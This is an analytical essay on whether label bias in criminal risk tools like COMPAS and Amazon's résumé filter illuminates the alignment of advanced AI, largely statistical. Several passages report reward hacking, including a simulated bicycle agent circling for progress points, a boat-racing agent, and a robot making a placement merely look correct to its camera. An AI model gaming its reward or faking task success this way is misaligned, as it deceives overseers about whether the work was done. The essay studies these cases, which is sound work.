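# Whether label-bias failures in social prediction illuminate the alignment of advanced AI

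## The argument and the terms it uses

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools, statistical models that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime after release. Police never learn of many crimes, so developers train these tools on records of new arrests instead. If police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests well and still be wrong about who will reoffend.

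Employers have had similar trouble with software that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires. Several researchers and writers, the best known being the American author Brian Christian, hold that these failures are part of the same problem as a much larger worry, which is that people will give a very capable AI system a goal slightly different from the one they intended, and that the system will pursue the goal it was given. If they are right, researchers can learn something from parole scores about alignment, the task of getting advanced AI to do what people want. Critics answer that a biased arrest record is a data-quality problem, which better records would fix, and that people can learn little from it about machines that plan and act.

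### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

A courtroom model learns from past cases. Each case pairs facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier arrests, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to reproduce (for example, "rearrested within two years"). Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights on the facts. For each case, the training program compares the model's output with the label and shifts the weights slightly to bring the output closer. After enough rounds, the model usually gives sensible outputs for people outside the records too. Researchers call this supervised learning, and the process is broadly the same for a formula with six weights and a neural network with billions.

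Training looks for the model f that minimizes the average of L(f(x), y), where x stands for the facts, y for the label, and L for a penalty that grows with the distance between output and label. The true target, meaning what the people who commission the system want predicted, does not appear in that expression. Here the true target is whether the person commits another crime, and rearrest is a proxy for it, a measurable stand-in. An explainer in the AI Incident Database describes how COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, relies on correlations with rearrest, with arrests standing in for crimes.

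Choosing a proxy is rarely straightforward. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) draws on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, whose work includes turning concepts like a patient's "healthcare need" into something a model can predict. They went back and forth between what they hoped to measure and what practical constraints allowed.

Label bias is systematic error in the label as a measure of the true target. Random error matters less, because if a clerk lost one arrest record in ten by chance, the model's estimates would all fall by a tenth and the ranking of defendants would not change. Systematic error can create false differences between groups. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 40 of every 100 released defendants commit another crime, and that police arrest 30 of those 40 in the first neighbourhood but only 10 in the second. A model trained on unlimited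 arrest data, with neighbourhood among its inputs, would estimate the risk at 30% in the first and 10% in the second. Both figures are correct forecasts of arrest, but as forecasts of crime they show a threefold difference where there is none, and more records of the same kind would not correct this.

The size of the gap depends on the label. In CITRIS's *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, an interview with a University of California research institute, Christian compares two scores a pretrial tool might produce, one for failing to appear in court and one for committing a nonviolent offence. The court always knows who failed to appear, but the police never hear of most nonviolent crimes. So the same method, applied to the same defendants, can produce one score that predicts what it appears to predict and another that doesn't.

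In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being shown correct answers. It acts in an environment, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. A rule called the reward function scores its behaviour, either along the way or only at the end, and training pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour earns the most reward over time. Since a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, the training procedure also has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it.

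In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), Christian gives one of his favourite examples of a reward going wrong. A group of Danish researchers in the 1990s wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. A reward for arrival alone would have taught it nothing, because it would almost never arrive by accident, so the researchers added points for progress toward the goal. When they came back after a long weekend, the agent was riding in circles as fast as it could. It earned points on the half of each circle that led toward the destination and lost none on the other half.

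The bicycle and the arrest forecast both involve a specification gap, a difference between the objective that people give a system and the true target. When the gap lies in a reward function, researchers call it "reward misspecification". They use "reward hacking" for behaviour like the cyclist's, which raises the reward while lowering performance on what the designers wanted.

### Where the argument comes from

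Christian began full-time work on his third book in 2016. That summer the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, and Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast worries about advanced AI as research problems in ordinary machine learning. Christian told Wiblin and Harris he had a hunch that the movements behind these publications, one concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency and the other with technical safety, were "part of the same project", since both try to make machine learning systems do what people want. He meant this to cover everything from six-parameter formulas for parole recommendations to language models with 100 billion parameters.

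About half of the people Christian talked to disagreed. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, agreed early on and, by Christian's account, thought the two sets of problems were closely related "even at a technical level". In 2021 Christian believed that his view had aged well and that more people had moved toward it than away from it, though he gave no count.

"Same project" is a loose phrase. Heart surgeons and the people who set broken legs share the project of making patients well, but that doesn't imply that heart attacks and fractures have a common cause. Amodei's remark commits him to more than a shared project, because a relation at the technical level should show up in how the failures arise.

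*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) gives one name to gender-biased résumé filters, bail and parole scores, and risks to humanity's existence. In a passage reprinted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Christian defines the problem broadly, asking how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what people want. Any system that disappoints its makers in an important way would seem to fit that definition, so the shared name is weak evidence that these problems share a mechanism.

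Christian's discussion of rearrest itself is narrower. Page 76 of the book, again as SuperSummary reprints it, describes the gap between what people intend a risk tool to measure and what the data capture. The records show criminals who evade arrest as low-risk, and people whom the police watch too closely or courts wrongly convict as high-risk. The tool then recommends release or detention for others who resemble people in either group. If police also use such predictions to direct their own activity, that activity generates the next round of arrest data. The passage describes records and institutions, and doesn't compare them with agents or rewards. Christian covers the better-known dispute over COMPAS separately, about fifteen pages earlier. That dispute concerns how the tool's errors are distributed between Black and white defendants when rearrest counts as the truth.

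Christian gave a similar example from hiring on Tech Refactored (2022), a University of Nebraska podcast. Amazon had built and tried out a résumé filter that scored applicants by how closely the terms in their résumés matched those in the résumés of engineers it had already hired, and the filter marked people down for the word "women's". Amazon's team could not be confident of removing every such association and scrapped the model. Christian attributed the failure to machine learning's assumption that the future will be like the past. That explanation is about data, and it supports the critics' position at least as well as his own. Yet in the same conversation he traced the alignment problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose concern was with a machine's purpose rather than its data. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure of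 the purpose they put into it.

Christian's book connects these strands mostly through the order in which it presents them. Shah (2020), an alignment researcher's summary also titled *The Alignment Problem*, lists the book's early cases, including the COMPAS controversy and CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an agent piled up points instead of finishing the race. The middle part follows reinforcement learning through the history of psychology and computer science. Shah remarks that the links from those chapters to the gaming of specifications "aren't always explicit", though a knowledgeable reader can make them. The last part addresses objectives that people often cannot state. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he had deliberately avoided debate, preferring to tell stories until readers were drawn to the conclusion by themselves. This approach suits a popular book, but it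 leaves readers to work out the steps of the argument.

Some writers readily connect bias in social prediction with the alignment of advanced AI. Grabb (2024), in *The Alignment Problem*, a review for forensic psychiatrists, moves within a few paragraphs from biased sentencing algorithms to AI agents that may one day have to deal with suicidal patients. But research on AI safety and AI ethics remains largely separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far each of some 3,500 papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two.

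Neither count settles whether Christian is right, since two groups can work on the same problem without any contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do find strong overlap in transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which is perhaps more telling. Those are real common concerns, but Christian's thesis requires a common failure of objectives. Christian himself has continued to work across the two fields. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) presented *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an alignment paper on models that turn human ratings into rewards, at the main fairness conference.

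### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the thesis needs four premises.

1. A model trained on rearrest or on past hiring can meet its training objective and miss the true target.
2. An agent with a misspecified reward function can do the same.
3. The two gaps have the same structure and the same cause.
4. What the first gap teaches about causes, growth and cure holds for advanced AI.

The neighbourhood arithmetic shows that what premise 1 describes can happen, but real arrest and hiring records may not behave the same way as the invented ones. A conceptual objection is that a model that correctly predicts rearrest has not failed, and that the mistake is made by whoever reads its output as a forecast of crime. In Imbue (2021), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguished predicting the pixels of an image, which has a well-defined right answer, from predicting what he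 called normative properties, which has no such external answer. For normative properties, one has to ask who built the system and what they wanted from it. Predicting rearrest looks like the pixel case until someone asks what the forecast is for. Premise 1 therefore needs a person or an institution whose intention determines the true target, and courts, police and defendants may not intend the same one.

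The circling bicycle is a very clear example in support of premise 2. Sceptics can reply that such cases are mistakes in toy settings, which a competent engineer would notice and fix. Robert Wiblin made roughly that point when he interviewed Christian, saying that subtracting points for riding away from the goal removes the incentive to circle. But he added that such a fix tends to reveal another loophole, and Christian agreed, calling the process whack-a-mole.

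The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In its favour, supervised learning and reinforcement learning both drive a system toward a measured quantity, and neither procedure refers to the true target. A single product can also move from one kind of training to the other. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that social media companies used to rank posts and notifications with supervised learning, by predicting whether a user would engage. Users burned out and switched notifications off, so companies such as Facebook moved to reinforcement learning, which counts the later loss of a user against the notification that caused it. On that account, engagement was first a label and then a reward, and it is unlikely that the switch turned its shortcomings as a measure of what users want into an entirely different kind of problem.

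The objection is that a biased label is an error in the data, which a predictor merely copies, whereas a reward-seeking agent searches for a flaw and exploits it. Christian's wording leaves room for this objection. He complained to CITRIS that computer science courses take both the training data and the objective "as givens", so he treats them as two separate things that can be wrong. A label doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is both a record about the world and the target of training.

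Two gaps can also have the same structure but different causes. The bicycle's reward was wrong because researchers forgot a subtraction, while an arrest record is wrong because of where police patrol and whom they stop. Roytburg and Miller report that safety researchers often trace failure to a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that encode old inequities. Someone who takes the ethics view could accept that the two gaps have the same structure and still deny that they have the same cause.

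Premise 4 bundles together three claims. Lessons about causes have to carry over. So do lessons about growth, that is, about how the gap behaves under greater optimization pressure, meaning a harder search over a wider range of options. And so do lessons about cure. The premise is much easier to believe if advanced AI develops out of present methods, which is what Christian expected in 2021. He contrasted his view with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group whose members, as Wiblin put it, think that progress may come in sudden jumps and that nobody can make current approaches safe at high levels of capability. (Christian thought they were probably wrong and should have more money.)

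Critics of premise 4 say that the most dangerous failures of advanced AI would involve planning and concealment, and a parole formula can neither plan nor conceal. Christian partly conceded the point. He expected deliberate deception to come later, but for the time being he worried more about systems that do whatever works. One example was a robot that placed an object where it looked correctly positioned from the camera's angle but wasn't. Nobody had given the robot an example that distinguished correct placement from the appearance of it.

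### Three meanings of "illuminate"

People who say that label bias illuminates the alignment of advanced AI may be making stronger or weaker claims. The modest claim is that parole scores make a good teaching example. Christian described the opening third of his book this way to Wiblin and Harris, calling it an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought about AI safety and an "intuition pump". A teaching example needs only premises 1 and 2, plus enough resemblance between the two problems to get a beginner started. Physics teachers can usefully compare electric current to water in a pipe even though a cut wire doesn't leak.

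A stronger claim, that label bias and reward misspecification are instances of one kind of failure, requires premise 3. Christian comes closest to asserting it when he talks about whole societies. Governments and firms pursue GDP or quarterly profit, which track what people care about up to a point, and climate change is one result. He called the resemblance to reinforcement learning "more than analogous". Wiblin objected that everyone has long known about this mismatch, and that it persists because some groups profit from it and the rest cannot coordinate. Christian thought that was fair. The objection also applies to rearrest. A county may know that arrests are a poor measure of crime and keep the tool because it has nothing better, or because the results suit it. Much alignment research tries to find better ways to specify objectives, but these would not solve such a county's problem.

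The strongest claim is that past label-bias failures are evidence about how likely or how severe future failures will be. Christian comes close to making this claim. He told Wiblin and Harris that the field could perhaps stop using thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, because it now had real catastrophes to point to. He meant his familiar opening cases to prepare readers for "that sort of thing but worse", which is a forecast and therefore depends on premise 4.

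Alexander Chestnut, who reviewed the book for Hofstra University (2025), called most of its evidence anecdotal yet sufficient to demonstrate the enormous potential dangers of unaligned AI. The evidence supports the word "potential", because one good anecdote proves that a thing can happen. But anecdotes chosen because something went wrong cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, let alone how often it would happen in much more capable systems. That would require measuring the gap at several levels of optimization pressure. A parole formula with six weights, which does no searching once trained, provides one point near the bottom of that scale.

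## What rearrest records measure

The first premise was that a model trained on rearrest can meet its training objective and still miss the true target. Testing this premise on real courtroom tools requires a definition of label bias that statisticians can use in calculations.

### A definition and an example

Let Y be the true target, whether a released defendant commits another crime, and let Y' be the label, whether police arrest that defendant again. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. X stands for the facts that the model sees, such as age and past arrests. Given enough data, a well-trained model outputs E[Y' | X], the share of people with those facts whom police rearrest. The court wants E[Y | X], the share who reoffend. The model's systematic error is the difference:

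b(X) = E[Y' | X] − E[Y | X]

Label bias means that b is not zero. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term in this sense, for outcomes that researchers observe only with "systematic measurement error".

Arrests allow a more specific formula. If police never arrest an innocent person, the only possible error is a reoffender who gets away. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call such people "hidden recidivists". In their set-up

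E[Y' | X] = (1 − γ(X)) × E[Y | X]

where γ(X) is the share of reoffenders with facts X who escape arrest. If γ is the same for everyone, the ranking of defendants survives, as it did with the clerk who lost one record in ten. If γ changes with where people live, or with anything else connected to X, the ranking can go wrong as well.

Label bias is easy to confuse with random noise, unrepresentative samples and real differences in offending. Random noise, like the clerk's, is error unrelated to X. An unrepresentative sample covers the wrong mix of people, and more or better-chosen cases would fix it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this as a test. If a larger sample would not remove the error, the sample was not the problem. (Some researchers do call uneven arrests "sampling bias", because they think of arrests as a sample drawn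 from all crimes.) A real difference in offending is not an error. It means that E[Y | X] itself varies with X, and a good model should capture that variation.

Arrest records can't be used to distinguish a real difference in reoffending from label bias. Suppose that in each of two areas, like the neighbourhoods in the earlier example, 20% of released defendants reoffend, once each for simplicity. An offence leads to arrest 25% of the time in the first area and 50% of the time in the second, so police rearrest 5% of defendants in the first and 10% in the second. A model that learns these rates is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, meaning that police rearrest 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% risk. But it rates defendants in the second area as twice as risky as those in the first, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

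In a second case, an offence leads to arrest 25% of the time in both areas, but 20% of defendants reoffend in the first area and 40% in the second. The records again show rearrest rates of 5% and 10%, but this time the model's ratio is right. No amount of rearrest data could distinguish the two cases.

Uneven policing also distorts the model's inputs, because past arrests are among the main ones. In the first story, one past arrest implies about four offences in the first area and about two in the second, so the same record indicates less offending where policing is heavier. Yet a model trained on rearrest will give the person in the second area a higher score, because police are more likely to arrest that person again.

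### What the COMPAS dispute was about

The best-known dispute over a courtroom risk tool mostly did not address this problem. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different mistakes for Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it had given low scores more often to white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool (now called Equivant), and several academics replied that a given score meant the same thing in both groups. Black and white defendants with equal scores were rearrested at about the same rate.

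Both sides' figures could be right at once. Fogliato and colleagues recount that several papers soon showed that a tool cannot meet both standards when the groups have different rearrest rates, unless it never errs. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags as high-risk 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are later rearrested. It must then flag 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. It wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who are not rearrested (40%), but only 120 of the 700 in the second (17%).

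All of these percentages use rearrest as the measure of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that ProPublica defined recidivism as a "finger-printable arrest" with a charge and a filing. Northpointe's guide for practitioners refers to a new "offense" within two years, although the tool was trained on arrest data. If rearrest is a biased label, neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had measured error rates or calibration for reoffending itself.

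Fogliato and colleagues calculated how much label bias would overturn the findings. For convenience, they treated the records of Black defendants as complete and supposed that some white reoffenders had escaped arrest, so their results depend on the extra share of white reoffenders who escaped. They computed the best and worst cases over all the ways of distributing these hidden reoffenders among the white defendants with no new arrest, so they did not have to assume anything about who the hidden reoffenders were.

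On ProPublica's data, COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race. It might fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning people who reoffended without a recorded rearrest, and at 7% it would fail however they were distributed. A second test compares the groups at each of the tool's ten score levels, and its result is easier to overturn. Twenty hidden recidivists are enough if all of them have a score of 8, where the observed gap between the groups is already widest. Thirty are enough even if each score level has at most one for every ten white defendants with a recorded rearrest at that level.

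These are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues accept that such extreme patterns may be unlikely in practice, but the arrest data cannot rule them out. The calculation shows that the finding of calibration might not hold for reoffending, but it does not show that the finding is false.

They also tested the common view that the gaps in error rates are a harmless by-product of different rearrest rates. If 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, Black and white defendants would reoffend equally often. The gaps would remain even then, and for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists, they would be wider than those ProPublica found. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, COMPAS scores about 0.69 on rearrest in both groups, but under the 12% assumption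 its accuracy in predicting reoffending among white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The records showed that 13,552 white offenders had reoffended. If police had missed another 1,001, or 6.9% of all white offenders who reoffended, the score would be calibrated.

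### Which way the bias runs

Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes. Researchers put more trust in arrests as a measure of violent crime, because police have less discretion about whether to make an arrest. Some recent evaluations of risk tools count only violent arrests for this reason.

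*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compares how often violent incidents led to an arrest when the offender was Black and when the offender was white. It uses nearly 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
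|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested white offenders at higher rates in every category, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Geography explains much of the gap. Memphis and Nashville closely resemble the two invented areas, with police making arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders much more. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

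Even so, some difference remained within individual police agencies, usually in the same direction. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations that they cannot test with their data. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents may be less willing to help police they distrust. They also tried to isolate the role of the offender's race with a regression that holds other recorded circumstances constant. The estimate changed in size and even in sign depending on which incidents they included, and they do not interpret it as causal.

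A risk tool trained on Tennessee's violent rearrests would probably underestimate the danger from offenders in Memphis, a group in which Black people are heavily over-represented. This label bias runs in the opposite direction from the kind critics of COMPAS usually have in mind. A tool that predicts violent rearrest may also rate sex offenders as safer than people who commit aggravated assault, even if both groups are equally likely to reoffend, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

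The data omit many crimes because they contain only those that police know about. According to a national survey, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Some agencies may leave out incidents that ended without an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places. The records also class most Hispanic people as white.

Arrest rates alone do not show how much the bias changes anyone's score. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates this for four scores from tools in current use. Two come from the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, and the others are Virginia's pretrial instrument and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The researchers calculated all four for 10,000 people with court records in Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black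 and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of the scale, which looks modest.

However, people with equal numbers of arrests may have committed unequal numbers of crimes, so Zilka and colleagues estimated the crimes that had not led to arrest. They took arrest rates from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use and drunk driving and another that asks victims about crimes against them, and divided arrests by these rates to estimate total crimes. If a group has 100 arrests for some offence and the arrest rate is 10%, its members committed about 1,000 such offences, of which 900 are missing from the records. The researchers assigned the missing crimes at random to people in the group, giving those who already had arrests of that type a higher chance.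 When they matched people again on the partly simulated record of crimes, the gap between Black and white scores grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

The direction of this result was more or less guaranteed, because a tool that counts arrests has to give higher scores to people whom police arrest more often for the same conduct. The result adds an estimate of the gap's size and shows that an audit comparing people with equal arrest records would miss most of it. The size changed fairly little when the researchers varied how many of the missing crimes they assigned to people with a record and how strongly past arrests increased a person's share of those crimes. Multiplying the arrest rates for Black people by five roughly doubled the gap.

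Matching Hispanic and white people on crimes produced no comparable rise in the gap, although Hispanic people had higher arrest rates for several offences in the surveys. The estimates varied with the assumptions. The victim survey had too little data on Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used white arrest rates for most crimes, which may have hidden an effect. They also applied national arrest rates to a single county, and nobody has data showing how missing crimes are distributed among people with and without long records.

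The apparent conflict between Zilka and colleagues' results and the figures for violent crime probably comes from the mix of offences. Drug offences and drunk driving are very common, and few of them lead to arrest. On the simulated records, the Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest showed a gap of about 7 points, while its score for violent arrests alone showed a gap of under 5. The direction and size of label bias in criminal records therefore depend on the offence, the place and what a particular tool counts.

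### When more information makes a forecast worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that giving a model more facts can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers often include every fact they have, assuming that training will filter out the useless ones.

Let Z be a fact that the developers might add to X, such as the neighbourhood. The simple forecast is E[Y' | X] and the complex forecast is E[Y' | X, Z], each with unlimited training data. The complex forecast can't be worse at predicting the label. For the true target, the theorem gives the exact change in mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome) when the developers add Z:

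change in error = G − 2C

where

G = E[Var(Y' | X)] − E[Var(Y' | X, Z)]

C = E[Cov(E[Y' | X, Z], Y | X)]

G is the variation in the label that Z explains once X is known, and it is never negative. C measures how much the complex forecast and the true target rise and fall together among people with the same X. Adding Z spreads the forecasts out, which increases the error by G, and the spread offsets this only to the extent that it follows the true target.

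When the label and the target are the same, C equals G, so adding Z lowers the error by G and the usual advice is correct. But the formula implies that adding Z raises the error on the true target whenever C is less than half of G. If Z changes the forecast at all, this includes every case where C is zero or negative, as well as cases where C is positive but small.

A corollary covers the case where Z is a single feature and the forecast is linear in it. Adding Z then makes prediction of the true target worse if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the target or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

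In the first two-area example, area has zero correlation with the target. Suppose the areas are equal in size and the model has no other information about anyone. Without the area, it forecasts a 7.5% risk for everybody. With the area, it forecasts 5% for people in one and 10% for people in the other. Using the area lowers the mean squared error on rearrest by 0.000625 and raises the error on reoffending by the same amount. Both changes are tiny, but collecting more rearrest records would not reverse either one.

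Controlling for past arrests can turn the zero correlation between policing and reoffending negative. Among people with the same arrest record, those who live under heavier policing have probably committed fewer crimes, and past crime predicts future crime. So once the model includes the arrest record, heavier policing is associated with more rearrest but less reoffending. Statisticians call the arrest record a collider because policing and crime both affect it. The argument assumes that neighbourhood has little influence on crime itself. If that influence is strong, the correlation with reoffending turns positive, and adding neighbourhood to the model may help predict reoffending.

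Independent noise does not have this effect. Suppose Y' = Y + S, where the error S is independent of X and Z. The forecast of the label is then the forecast of the target plus a constant, so any fact that improves one will improve the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove this, which shows that label error does the damage only when it is related to X or Z.

They then tried the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, all from 2013 to 2019. Their complex model used age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The simple model left out the district. Both learned from real rearrests. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and district:

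Pr(reoffends) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. They repeated the exercise for a range of values of ρ, the assumed link between district and crime among people of the same age and record. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) reported in a preprint with the same title that the simple model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

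This test uses real arrests, but it does not establish whether American courts should leave neighbourhood out, because the researchers supplied ρ themselves. It shows that the right decision depends on ρ, which is absent from the data. A developer who checks both models against rearrest will choose the complex one whatever the value of ρ.

This gives Christian's thesis stronger support than premise 1 requires. A change that improves performance on the label worsens performance on the target, and this happens in a three-input formula that does no planning or search once trained. The point holds whether or not courts use such a model, and many common risk tools already leave out location.

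### What follows for fairness and for repair

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question the common argument that making a risk tool fairer makes it less accurate, so that courts release more dangerous people. They say this tradeoff may be an illusion. They adjusted a model trained on the COMPAS data until it rated Black people and others as high-risk at nearly equal rates. Its accuracy at predicting rearrest fell by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. But in their view COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending and not as a measure of rearrest, so the adjusted model may be no worse at predicting reoffending, which is what courts care about.

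The two-area example partly supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. In the first story, giving both areas the same forecast raises the error on rearrest by 0.000625 and lowers the error on reoffending by the same amount. In the second story, where people in the second area actually reoffend twice as often, the same adjustment raises the error on reoffending by 0.004375, seven times as much. The rearrest records are identical in both stories. "Need not be a loss" is therefore correct, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, saying that accuracy on the desired prediction should not fall because the adjustment corrects for the biased label. That would require the adjustment to match the bias in direction and size. They also say that courts want to know about violent crime, and for robbery and assault, the arrest rates in the 16 states would require a correction in the opposite direction.

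They also check the models against follow-up data on who "reoffends". These data come from ProPublica, which counted a new arrest as recidivism, so the check uses the disputed label again and can't show how accuracy in predicting crime changed.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a model can produce a larger disparity than the one in its training data, which counters the objection that a predictor merely copies its data. In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to fall into the high-risk class. When they trained an ordinary statistical model on that data, the ratio in its predictions was 2.66. Some widening is expected from any model that must answer yes or no, because it turns risks of 45% and 55% into a no and a yes.

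Modelling how crimes turn into arrests is a more direct remedy than equalizing scores. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, did this with simulated data from the set-up that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had used to illustrate their theorem. Their model treats offending as unobserved and assumes that it leads to arrest at a rate that depends on the neighbourhood. It predicted offending better than either the simple or the complex forecast, and nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. It did so while keeping the neighbourhood as an input, so developers who understand how the label arises have a better option than deleting a harmful feature.

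But Mikhaeil and colleagues had to give the model rough values for the effects of neighbourhood on crime and of crime on arrests, which they knew because they had written the simulation. When they supplied wrong values, the predictions got worse, and a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on crime brought back the systematic errors between neighbourhoods. Blood tests can show how many people have an undiagnosed disease such as diabetes, and a developer can put that information into the model. No equivalent test exists for crime. Surveys of victims and offenders help, but Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that predictions of crime from arrests will always depend on prior assumptions about crime.

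## Hiring and health-care labels

An arrest record is a faulty measure of crime, but it usually reflects something the defendant did. Employers, by contrast, often train screening software on whom their recruiters picked in the past, so the software learns to predict recruiters' choices.

### Outcome labels and decision labels

An outcome label, such as a worker's performance rating or the amount a health system spent on a patient, records how something turned out, usually with some error. A decision label records a choice somebody made, such as whether a recruiter invited an applicant to an interview. Training on a biased outcome label makes a model mispredict the outcome. If a model is instead trained on recruiters' decisions, it can predict them perfectly, and it then reproduces the recruiters' prejudices along with their good judgment.

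*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) divides label bias in a similar way. A "construct gap" occurs when the label measures something other than the true target, as when grades stand in for a student's success. "Label measurement bias" occurs when the label measures the right thing but does so less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for instance, miss dangerously low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. "Human labeling bias" comes from the people who supply the labels.

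The line between outcomes and decisions isn't sharp. A performance rating is a manager's opinion, and an arrest is partly an officer's choice. Some hiring labels also combine the two. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe a common practice in which developers count an applicant as a success if the company hired that person and as a failure otherwise, even if nobody ever interviewed the applicant. Let I be 1 if a recruiter grants an interview, and let Y be 1 if an interview would lead to a hire. The label is then I × Y. If recruiters know nothing relevant beyond the facts X, the model learns

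E[I × Y | X] = Pr(I = 1 | X) × E[Y | X]

This is the earlier formula for arrests, with the interview rate in place of the arrest rate. Suppose recruiters interview 10% of applicants from famous universities and 5% of applicants from other universities, and one interview in five leads to a hire in both groups. The model forecasts a 2% chance of being hired for the first group and 1% for the second, although the applicants are equally good.

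### Amazon's abandoned tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the main account of Amazon's résumé filter, is a Reuters report based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés and gave applicants one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and it favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

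Dastin gives no error rates and doesn't say how many women were affected. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its output. Most importantly here, Dastin doesn't report what label the models learned from. He writes that they learned patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

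Whether a male-dominated sample could cause the penalty depends on the missing detail, though many people take the sample as the explanation. If 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, it hires 90 men and 10 women. In a model trained to separate hired from rejected applicants, the word "women's" would then make no difference. Having few women in the data makes the estimate for women less certain, but doesn't lower it. Such a model would penalize the word only if the company had hired women at a lower rate than men with otherwise similar résumés. The lower rate could come from prejudice in the hiring decisions used as labels, or from a real difference that the résumés don't show.

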